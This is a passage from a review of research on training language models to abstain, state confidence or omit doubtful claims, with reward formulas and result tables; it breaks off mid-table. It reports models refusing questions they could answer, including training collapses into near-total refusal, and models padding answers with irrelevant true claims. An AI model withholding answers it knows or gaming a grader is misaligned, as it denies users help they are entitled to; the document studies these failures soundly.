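The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering, and the last is a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point. The factor $s(1-s)$ multiplies all three terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the reward and the penalty barely affect a model that has almost stopped answering.

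Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They trained it on a mixture of factual questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average, and tracked 500 other questions that the model could reliably answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these 500 questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In control runs that ignored the rewards from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

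Of all these studies, this result most clearly distinguishes a model that refuses to answer from one that has lost the ability to. On an ordinary benchmark, the model's accuracy would have fallen to nearly zero, although it could still answer almost every question. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed into refusing equally fast, refused nearly every question for about 6,000 steps, and then started answering again. However, the researchers designed the mixture to provoke a collapse, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, which makes the choice more abrupt than in ordinary text.

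### When does a model tip over?

If a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its only sensible strategies are to answer every question or to answer none. If its overall accuracy is $a$, answering every question earns an average reward of $a-\lambda(1-a)$ per question, and answering none earns $r$. As a rough prediction, training will end at whichever strategy earns more.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a version of this prediction on school mathematics in *Honesty Is a Race*. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 70.1% of its answers right before training, so with $r=0$ the two strategies tie at a penalty of about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but at about 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of new problems. It may have kept answering at the lower penalty because its accuracy improved during training, as it did in their related experiments, where a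 model could recover if its answers improved quickly enough.

The same prediction fits a test on medical questions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. They kept $\lambda=1$ and varied the reward for abstaining. Before training and without the extra option, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% right and Qwen-3-4B got 67.5% right.

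| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At Granite's starting accuracy, answering every question earns an average reward of −0.06, so abstaining on every question earns more once the reward for abstaining exceeds −0.06. Granite switched from mostly answering to mostly abstaining when that reward was between −0.25 and 0. For Qwen the threshold is 0.35, just above the highest abstention reward tested, and Qwen never abstained on every question. Granite's total abstention may therefore be a sensible response to the reward, for a model that is right less than half the time and can't reliably distinguish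 the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong.

Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% before training to 10.3% at the highest reward. Offering "I don't know" as an option accounted for part of that fall, cutting wrong answers to 27.3% without any training. Relative to that baseline, training lowered accuracy by 17.4 points and raised abstention by 33.7 points, so about half the withheld answers would have been right. That is below the 65% threshold, so withholding them was consistent with the reward. But blind guesses among four options are right only a quarter of the time, so many of the withheld answers reflected real knowledge. Because the test set had only about 100 questions, each percentage is uncertain by up to 10 points either way.

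### TruthRL and KARL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known success of the three-way reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with $r=0$ and $\lambda=1$. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that treated abstentions as errors. The table shows the results on CRAG when the models received retrieved documents.

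| Training | Llama: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 49.0 / 38.4 / 12.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 53.7 / 45.3 / 1.0 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 50.4 / 17.3 / 32.3 |

Both models got more questions right after three-way training than before it, and wrong answers fell by more than half. Accuracy was still three or four points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. Only about 16% of Llama's withheld answers and 11% of Qwen's would have been right. The accuracy gap grew to 8 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen when averaged over CRAG and three question sets that the models hadn't trained on, and a little over 20% of the withheld answers would have been right.

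The three-way reward did much worse in *KARL*, which trained the same two models on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. After training, Qwen answered 11.9% of the test questions correctly and 5.1% wrongly, and abstained on 83.0%. It had answered 23.0% correctly before training. Che and colleagues offer a likely explanation, which is that a model stops answering only if answering everything loses points on the training questions. Before training, both models gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG with documents, but far more wrong than right on NaturalQuestions, which *KARL* used without documents.

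The KARL method adjusts the reward to what the model currently knows. If any reply in a group is correct, correct replies earn 1 and all others, including abstentions, lose 1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers lose 1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, which keeps the model answering while it improves. In the second stage, all questions use the adjusted reward. These are Llama's results on NaturalQuestions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions it hadn't trained on.

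| Training | NaturalQuestions: correct / wrong / abstained | BioASQ: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |

KARL cut Llama's wrong answers by more than two thirds and slightly raised its accuracy. Training on the same questions with the right-or-wrong reward led to higher accuracy than KARL, by 13.6 points on NaturalQuestions and 8.3 on BioASQ. About a third of the answers the KARL model withheld on NaturalQuestions would have been right, and about a quarter on BioASQ. With the fixed three-way reward, the figures were 40% and 47%, which are close to the threshold, and the withheld answers probably included many the model knew.

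*TIAR* makes a similar correction by adding $1-2\hat p$ to the result that GRPO computes for each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's attempts that were correct. This encourages abstention on questions the model mostly fails and discourages it elsewhere. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, the corrected reward beat the uncorrected one on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was practically the same (72.6 against 72.7). These results come from one training run on 656 questions, so the 17 wins are weak evidence of an improvement.

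As the reward for abstaining rises, each additional abstention is more likely to replace a correct answer. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward from −0.5 to 0, Llama abstained on 8.6 more questions per 100 and lost 1.1 correct answers. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 added 9.7 abstentions and lost 6.1 correct answers, so most of the answers it newly withheld would have been right.

Mohamadi and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the penalty for errors on competition mathematics, using Qwen3.5-4B. With no penalty, the model got about 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only one point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. By the same calculation as before, three quarters of the withheld answers would have been correct. Withholding them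 is reasonable at that penalty, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 91%, but the model's score on an accuracy benchmark would fall by 26 points.

### Search agents and a reward of 0.05

An agent that searches for information is more prone to give up, because refusing takes one step and answering may take many. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount for a refusal.

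A refusal reward of 0.05 should make the agent refuse only when its chance of success is below 5%. An agent trained from scratch with this reward refused 99.9% of questions and got none right, while one trained without it refused 1.7% and got 49.3% right. The first agent therefore earned about 0.05 per question when it could have learned to earn nearly 0.5. Unlike Granite's refusals, this is plainly a failure of training. It probably happened because the agent's early searches seldom succeeded, so refusing earned more reward at that stage, and the agent stopped searching before it could improve.

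The collapse didn't happen when the agent first learned to imitate 5,000 example searches by a stronger model. Even with a refusal reward of 0.2, it then answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly, and refused 23.9%. With no reward for refusing, it got 55.2% right and 43.6% wrong. About 28% of the withheld answers would have been right, which is above the 20% threshold, so the agent refused too often even by the standard of its own reward.

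Zhang, Fan and colleagues then set the refusal reward separately for each question. They first measured the share of attempts, $p$, in which an agent trained without refusals solved it. The base reward for refusing is $1-p^{\gamma}$, where a smaller $\gamma$ makes the agent less likely to refuse. At $\gamma=0.2$, refusing a question that the earlier agent solved half the time earns 0.13, and refusing one that it practically never solved earns 0.45. If the agent refuses more often than expected, the reward for refusing drops, to as low as −1.

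With the warm-up, this agent answered 52.9% of questions correctly and 27.9% incorrectly, and refused 19.2%. Its accuracy was only 2.3 points lower than that of the agent that got no reward for refusing, and about 13% of the answers it withheld would have been right. Trained from scratch, the adaptive agent refused 24.6% of questions instead of nearly all of them. The researchers chose $\gamma=0.2$ because it gave the best results on the benchmarks they report, so those results probably overstate the method's performance a little, but neighbouring values performed similarly.

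### One model for many thresholds

Each of these models learns a single level of caution, so a developer who wants both a bold and a careful assistant would have to train two models. An open rubric would avoid this if a model could learn to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained such a model and explained why an earlier attempt had failed.

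They traced the failure partly to dividing by the standard deviation. In a group with four abstentions and four wrong answers, a penalty of $\lambda$ gives an average reward of $-\lambda/2$ and a standard deviation of $\lambda/2$. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation then gives each abstention +1 and each wrong answer −1, whatever the size of the penalty. In such groups, a stated threshold of 90% has the same effect as one of 50%. The penalty's size affects training only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

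He and colleagues removed the division, but questions with high thresholds then dominated the training, because the penalty for a threshold $t$ is $t/(1-t)$, which reaches 9 at 90% and keeps growing. To correct this, they multiplied all rewards for a question by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. This shrinks the large penalties but leaves the threshold unchanged, because it scales the rewards for every outcome equally.

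Researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics and factual questions. As the stated confidence threshold for answering rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, it gave roughly 55 correct and 26 wrong answers at the lowest threshold, and 41 correct and 10 wrong at the highest. The model followed the instruction only partly, since at least 90% of its answers should have been correct at the 90% threshold.

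### Lost guesses or lost ability?

With a threshold of zero, He and colleagues' models must answer every question, so their ability can be measured without abstentions. The table compares these answers with those of models trained on a right-or-wrong reward.

| Accuracy with abstention switched off | 4B, right-or-wrong | 4B, many thresholds | 30B, right-or-wrong | 30B, many thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
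| All eight benchmarks, pooled | 58.2% | 57.4% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.3% | 92.2% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.5% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 35.9% | 36.2% | 46.5% | 47.1% |

The smaller model lost less than a point overall, and the larger one lost nothing. When the prompt asks for an answer, these models therefore recover almost all the accuracy they lose at higher thresholds. This is the best evidence that a model can learn to abstain without losing ability, and it covers several subjects outside the training data.

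Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles suggest the same thing. When a model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, they asked it the same question again, and the share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it could evidently solve most of the puzzles it had declined. Another model, trained with a penalty of 10, briefly abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles and then returned to about 10%, which suggests that it had kept the skill while abstaining. A model trained with a penalty of 20 came to abstain on every puzzle.

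*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same questions before and after TruthRL's training, using three models and three sets of factual questions. In all nine combinations, training corrected more answers than it made wrong, with an average net gain of 5% of the questions answered. About 84% of the abstentions were on questions that the model had originally got wrong. The other 16% were on questions that it had originally got right, which suggests moderate over-abstention.

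Using the three-way reward to reduce hallucinations about facts can lower a model's score on unrelated reasoning tasks. In *KARL*'s experiments, training Llama this way on factual questions didn't harm its score in school mathematics, which rose from 83.7% to 85.5%. But its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. Abstentions rose from 2.1% to 28.1% and wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 18.5%, so the score probably dropped because the model's caution spread to a new kind of task. About 42% of the withheld answers would have been right. The KARL method reduced the loss to 1.8 points.

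Some models trained by imitation also clearly lost ability. Llama got 83.0% of school mathematics problems right before Wei and colleagues trained it to imitate correct answers to factual questions, and only 16.3% afterwards. The trained model never abstained, so excessive caution can't explain the loss. The R-Tuning version abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got about a quarter of the rest right. The TruthRL version, by contrast, got 84.6% right and 12.7% wrong.

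Jha and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained Granite to imitate refusals before reinforcement learning. Before either stage, the model got 46% of competition mathematics problems right when it had the option to abstain. After both stages, with a reward of −0.95 for abstaining, it got 25.2% right and 69.4% wrong, and abstained on 5.4%. Solving every problem it declined would have raised its accuracy to only 30.6%. Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy to 66%, but the model never learned to abstain because it had almost never done so at the start.

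With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, Qwen-3-4B never abstained on the medical questions, but its accuracy fell from 67.5% before training to 60.6% after. Abstention can't explain this drop. Reinforcement learning itself may have caused it, but the test had so few questions that the drop could easily be chance.

### Leaving the decision to a separate filter

Because training one model both to answer and to abstain can go wrong, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the model only for accuracy and used a second component to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The system withheld answers with low estimates. When it answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, its error rate on the questions it answered was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, but a developer can adjust the filter at any time and switch it off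 for a benchmark that rewards guessing.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared several versions of reinforcement learning with a trained filter on Qwen3-14B, using thresholds of 65% and 85%. None of the changes to the reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain, although each run used only 504 questions. On trivia questions, the trained filter released 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. A simpler filter that used the model's own confidence released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. But on another dataset, the trained filter scored worse than a system that abstained on every question.

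### What changes when people supply the reward

The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. In the medical test, a high reward for abstaining did much less harm to the more accurate model. Frontier models may therefore be less likely to abstain on ordinary questions, although nobody has published the same experiment on one.

The researchers set the values of the three-way rewards themselves, and a program or another language model decided whether each answer was correct, so none of these rewards came from human preferences. Wei and colleagues also included a baseline they call RLHF. In three of four comparisons, each averaged over four question sets, it changed the abstention rate by less than three percentage points. In the fourth, Llama without documents, abstention rose by about 7 points and accuracy fell by 11. So this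 version of RLHF neither eliminated abstention nor taught it reliably.

Ordinary RLHF could reverse the pressure to abstain. In the earlier tests, reward models mostly scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones. If a reward model also scores them above "I don't know", training on a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention makes the model less likely to abstain.

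## Training models to state their confidence or drop doubtful claims

A model that abstains withholds its whole answer, including guesses that would often have been right. It can instead give its best answer and say how likely that answer is to be correct. In a long answer, it can leave out only the claims it is unsure of. Accuracy tests don't score stated confidence, so a model that answers every question can express doubt without losing points, unless learning to do so makes its answers worse.

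### A reward for accurate confidence

The best-known method for short answers is RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

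$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The table shows this calculation for a hard question, which the model has a 30% chance of getting right, and an easier one, which it has an 80% chance of getting right.

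| Stated confidence | Expected reward, $p=0.3$ | Expected reward, $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 100% | −0.40 | 0.60 |

Some other penalties for miscalibration would encourage wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer to the hard question scores −0.31 on average, so the model would do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence, which scores 0. Damani and colleagues produced this behaviour in a toy task where a model had to predict which of five outcomes would come next. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time and got nothing right, compared with 34.4% right with the Brier score. On real questions, the logarithmic version didn't fall into this pattern, though it was slightly less accurate.

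RLCR also changes how much reward a model gains by becoming more accurate. Under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, it adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The best policy is the same under both rewards, but a model gains less under RLCR by improving on questions it usually gets wrong.

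### Accuracy and calibration after RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained most of their models on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the models often had to answer without enough evidence. The table compares ordinary correctness-based RL with RLCR. The new tasks cover trivia, science, common sense and, for the models trained on HotpotQA, mathematics.

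| Model and training questions | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 50.8% → 49.3% | 0.48 → 0.20 |
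| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 65.5% → 65.6% | 0.29 → 0.17 |

Accuracy on the trained task fell by less than a point in every comparison, which is within the margin of error. On new tasks it rose in two cases and fell in two. The largest gain, 2.3 points, came mostly from two mathematics tests.

MIT's announcement, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026), reports that RLCR cut calibration error "by up to 90 percent" without any loss of accuracy. The 90% figure matches the first row, where the error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.03. In the other rows, the error fell by 36% to 76% on the trained task and by 41% to 58% on new tasks. Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three models, had the smallest cut on both kinds of task.

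Ordinary RL is also an easy baseline to beat, because it doesn't train the model to state its confidence. A stronger baseline is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. It reached a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on new tasks, not far behind RLCR, and because it is separate, it can't make the answers worse. But RLCR needs only one model, and its confidence was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on new tasks.

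Calibration error doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that answered about 62% of HotpotQA questions correctly and said "62%" after every answer would have almost no calibration error, but users couldn't tell which answers to trust. Given one right answer and one wrong one, RLCR assigned the higher confidence to the right one about 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on new tasks. Ordinary RL scored 50%, the same as guessing. RLCR's stated confidence is therefore informative, but a user who relies on it will still make many mistakes.

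In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, no model correctly named the winner of a 2018 oceanography award. After ordinary RL, the model named the wrong scientist and reported 100% confidence. After RLCR, it gave another wrong name, but noted that this person was not well known in the field and reported 25% confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found the same shift from confident errors to uncertain ones in its own experiments. It traces the improvement to a weak confidence signal already present in the pretrained model, which training made the model express more faithfully.

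### Where RLCR costs accuracy

Other researchers have found larger losses. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trained three base models on HotpotQA. Ordinary RL raised their accuracy by an average of 32.1% relative to their starting accuracy, and RLCR raised it by 20.8%. A model that began at 50% would therefore reach about 66% with ordinary RL and 60% with RLCR. RLCR reduced calibration error by only 27%. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) reports that RLCR also trailed ordinary RL on Llama-3.2-3B and produced more wrong answers with low confidence. RLCR's weaker incentive on hard questions could explain this, because a small model faces more questions that it usually gets wrong.

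Both papers propose alternatives to RLCR, and RLCR may have been tuned less carefully than the new methods. The alternative in *Scaling with Confidence* was more accurate than ordinary RL with the same Llama model and still greatly reduced calibration error, so the loss of accuracy is not inevitable.

A model may also score lower because it enters its answers incorrectly, rather than because it has lost knowledge. Damani and colleagues tested a version of RLCR for mathematics in which the model first learned to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on new tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this step. The researchers read the replies and found that the model often reached the right answer but then entered an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a short warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

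Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. He et al. compared RLCR with their own method, which trains a model to follow a stated threshold, on models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods were similarly well calibrated at the smaller size, but RLCR was overconfident more often at the larger one. None of the experiments used a frontier model.

### Who gives credit for stated confidence?

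A wrong answer given with 25% confidence affects accuracy, error rate, hallucination rate and net score as much as one given with 100% confidence. RLCR avoids the accuracy penalty for abstaining because the model still answers, but stating low confidence in a wrong answer doesn't improve its score on most measures of hallucination.

Using stated confidence to filter out doubtful answers lowers accuracy, as any other form of abstention does. But confidence can also raise accuracy. When Damani and colleagues had the model answer each question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence worked better than a majority vote.

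No human judges took part, so it is unknown whether people would like these answers. RLCR puts the confidence figure in a separate field. A chatbot could hide that field from users without losing approval, but then they would get no warning. If the figure is visible, later RLHF might undo the training, since reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. Leng and colleagues' corrected rewards are one way to prevent that.

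### Fewer false claims, or just fewer claims?

A single confidence figure is not very informative for a biography with 40 claims, some accurate and others invented. Researchers usually score such answers by splitting them into claims and searching for evidence for each one. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and the level of detail is the number of supported claims.

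Rewarding precision alone encourages short or vague answers. One true sentence has a precision of 100%, whereas a biography with 45 true claims and 5 false ones has 90%, and "she studied chemistry" is safer than naming the university and the year. Rewarding helpfulness has the opposite effect, as Lin and colleagues showed in *FLAME*, their 2024 study of factuality in alignment training. They used DPO to train Llama-2-70B on pairs of answers chosen for helpfulness, for factual precision or for both. The model itself judged helpfulness, rather than people. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers to general requests with those of the model trained for helpfulness alone.

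| Training | Precision, biographies | Correct / false claims per biography | Win rate, general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Then helpfulness | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50% (baseline) |
| Then precision | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Then both | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Full FLAME method | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training for helpfulness made biographies about a fifth longer and added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones to each. Training for precision removed some correct claims and some false ones, and the judge rated the results lower. The full method trained for both helpfulness and precision. It also changed the supervised stage so that, for factual requests, the model learned from answers it wrote from its own knowledge instead of human answers containing facts it might not know. Compared with training for helpfulness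 alone, the full method produced slightly more correct claims and 6.5 fewer false ones per biography, and the judge rated the results no lower.

FLAME's gain in precision has held up better than the finding that it came without lowering the win rate. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the FLAME models at the same size. Precision on biographies was 54.2%, higher than the published figure, but the win rate was 37.7% instead of 51.2%. They had to use different reward models and a different judge because the originals were no longer available or never released, so the original result may have been right for its own set-up, but it evidently doesn't carry over to every other one.

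### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used reinforcement learning with a reward designed to prevent short and evasive answers. If an answer has $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, the reward is

$$\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,b$$

The first term is approximately precision, and the second rewards detail. The last term rewards relevance and general quality. Its value $b$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise.

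The relevance term is necessary because a model can be accurate and detailed about the wrong subject. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rates are against the model before training, with GPT-4o as the judge.

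| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

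Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding factuality alone led to much shorter answers in their experiments, but the precision-only model in the table gave more supported claims than before. The reward formula probably explains the increase. Because of the 1 in the denominator, a single true claim earns 0.5 and 50 true claims earn 0.98, so even the precision reward favours some detail. Answers still became less relevant, and adding the detail term made this worse. The model with the highest precision and nearly the most supported claims had the lowest win rate because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements.

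The main model was rewarded for precision and relevance, with no separate term for detail. It made half as many unsupported claims and 23% more supported ones, and did slightly better with the judge. An equivalent model trained with DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. These figures suggest that a well-designed reward can reduce false claims without sacrificing detail or approval.

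Amatya and colleagues obtained much weaker results. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used a tenth of the published amount of training and updated only a small set of added parameters, so this is not a fair test of the full method. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, also fell by about 18 points, a loss that would not show up in scores for long answers alone.

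Standard graders count a supported claim as correct even if it is irrelevant to the question, and 36% of this model's biographies contained such claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a stricter reward that counts content towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary. It combines this precision score with coverage of the points that a good answer should include.

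### Removing doubtful claims one at a time

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer based mainly on the reliable steps. To create training examples, the researchers checked each step against web searches and had GPT-5 rewrite the original answers, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%.

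The trained models were scored by the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Coverage is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, up to a maximum of 1. If 20 of an answer's 30 claims are supported and 20 are expected, its precision is 67%, its coverage is 100% and its score is 80%. If the model drops ten claims, eight of them unsupported, 18 of the remaining 20 are supported. Precision and coverage are then both 90%, and so is the score. An answer with no supported claims, such as a refusal, scores zero.

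| Model | Before training | Training to abstain | RL for factuality | Sorting the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

Training models to abstain did badly because it discards a whole answer to avoid a few false claims. Sorting the reasoning improved every model, and among the Qwen3 models the gain grew with size, from 2.6 points to 5.6. That is mildly encouraging for larger models, although the largest Qwen3 model tested is still small, at 14 billion parameters. The same automatic grader labelled the training data and scored the results, so the gains may partly reflect what that grader accepts. The score doesn't measure whether readers prefer the more cautious answers.

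### Language models as judges of long answers

Language models judged all the win rates for FLAME and for Chen and colleagues' models. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because of the cost, citing an estimate of $4 to check one long answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a preference reward model to its factuality reward to keep answers readable. This may protect a model's win rate, but it could also bring back the bias against hedging that researchers have measured in such reward models.

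A good win rate also doesn't show that the judge detected the improvement in factuality. Before training their own models, Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. QwQ-32B had a precision of 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B, but GPT-4o preferred its answers 68% of the time. QwQ gave more supported claims than Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and its precision was ten points lower, yet GPT-4o still preferred it 55% of the time. In both cases, a developer who chose by win rate would pick the model that makes more false claims.

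## Accuracy and hallucination in released models

Most of the experiments that trained models to abstain or state their confidence used small models. Commercial chatbots are far larger, and tests of released models can show whether they become less accurate when they hallucinate less.

The fullest public record comes from AA-Omniscience, the test by Artificial Analysis that reports accuracy, hallucination rate and net score separately. Its first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and science. Jackson and colleagues had an automated agent write the questions from authoritative sources. Each requires a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better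 than answering wrongly.

The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough, so error rates on this test are probably much higher than in everyday use.

### Three scores from one set of answers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how the three scores fit together. In Jackson and colleagues' April 2026 results, it had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. It therefore answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the other 6%. Its hallucination rate was:

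$$\frac{37}{100-57}\approx 86\%$$

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the test at the time, but when it lacked the information to answer a question, it nearly always guessed instead of abstaining as instructed.

Two models can have very different hallucination rates but give nearly the same number of wrong answers. In Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of 50%, and Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku, with reasoning switched off, had a rate of 25%. Per 100 questions, Gemini gave about 22 wrong answers and 55 right ones, while Haiku gave about 21 wrong answers and 14 right ones.

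Knowing little doesn't make a model cautious either. Google's small Gemma 3 4B got 8% right and 91% wrong.

### The leaders from November 2025 to September 2026

The table shows the best-performing model on each measure in four sets of results from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis. All four sets use the first version of the test.

| Date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
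|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
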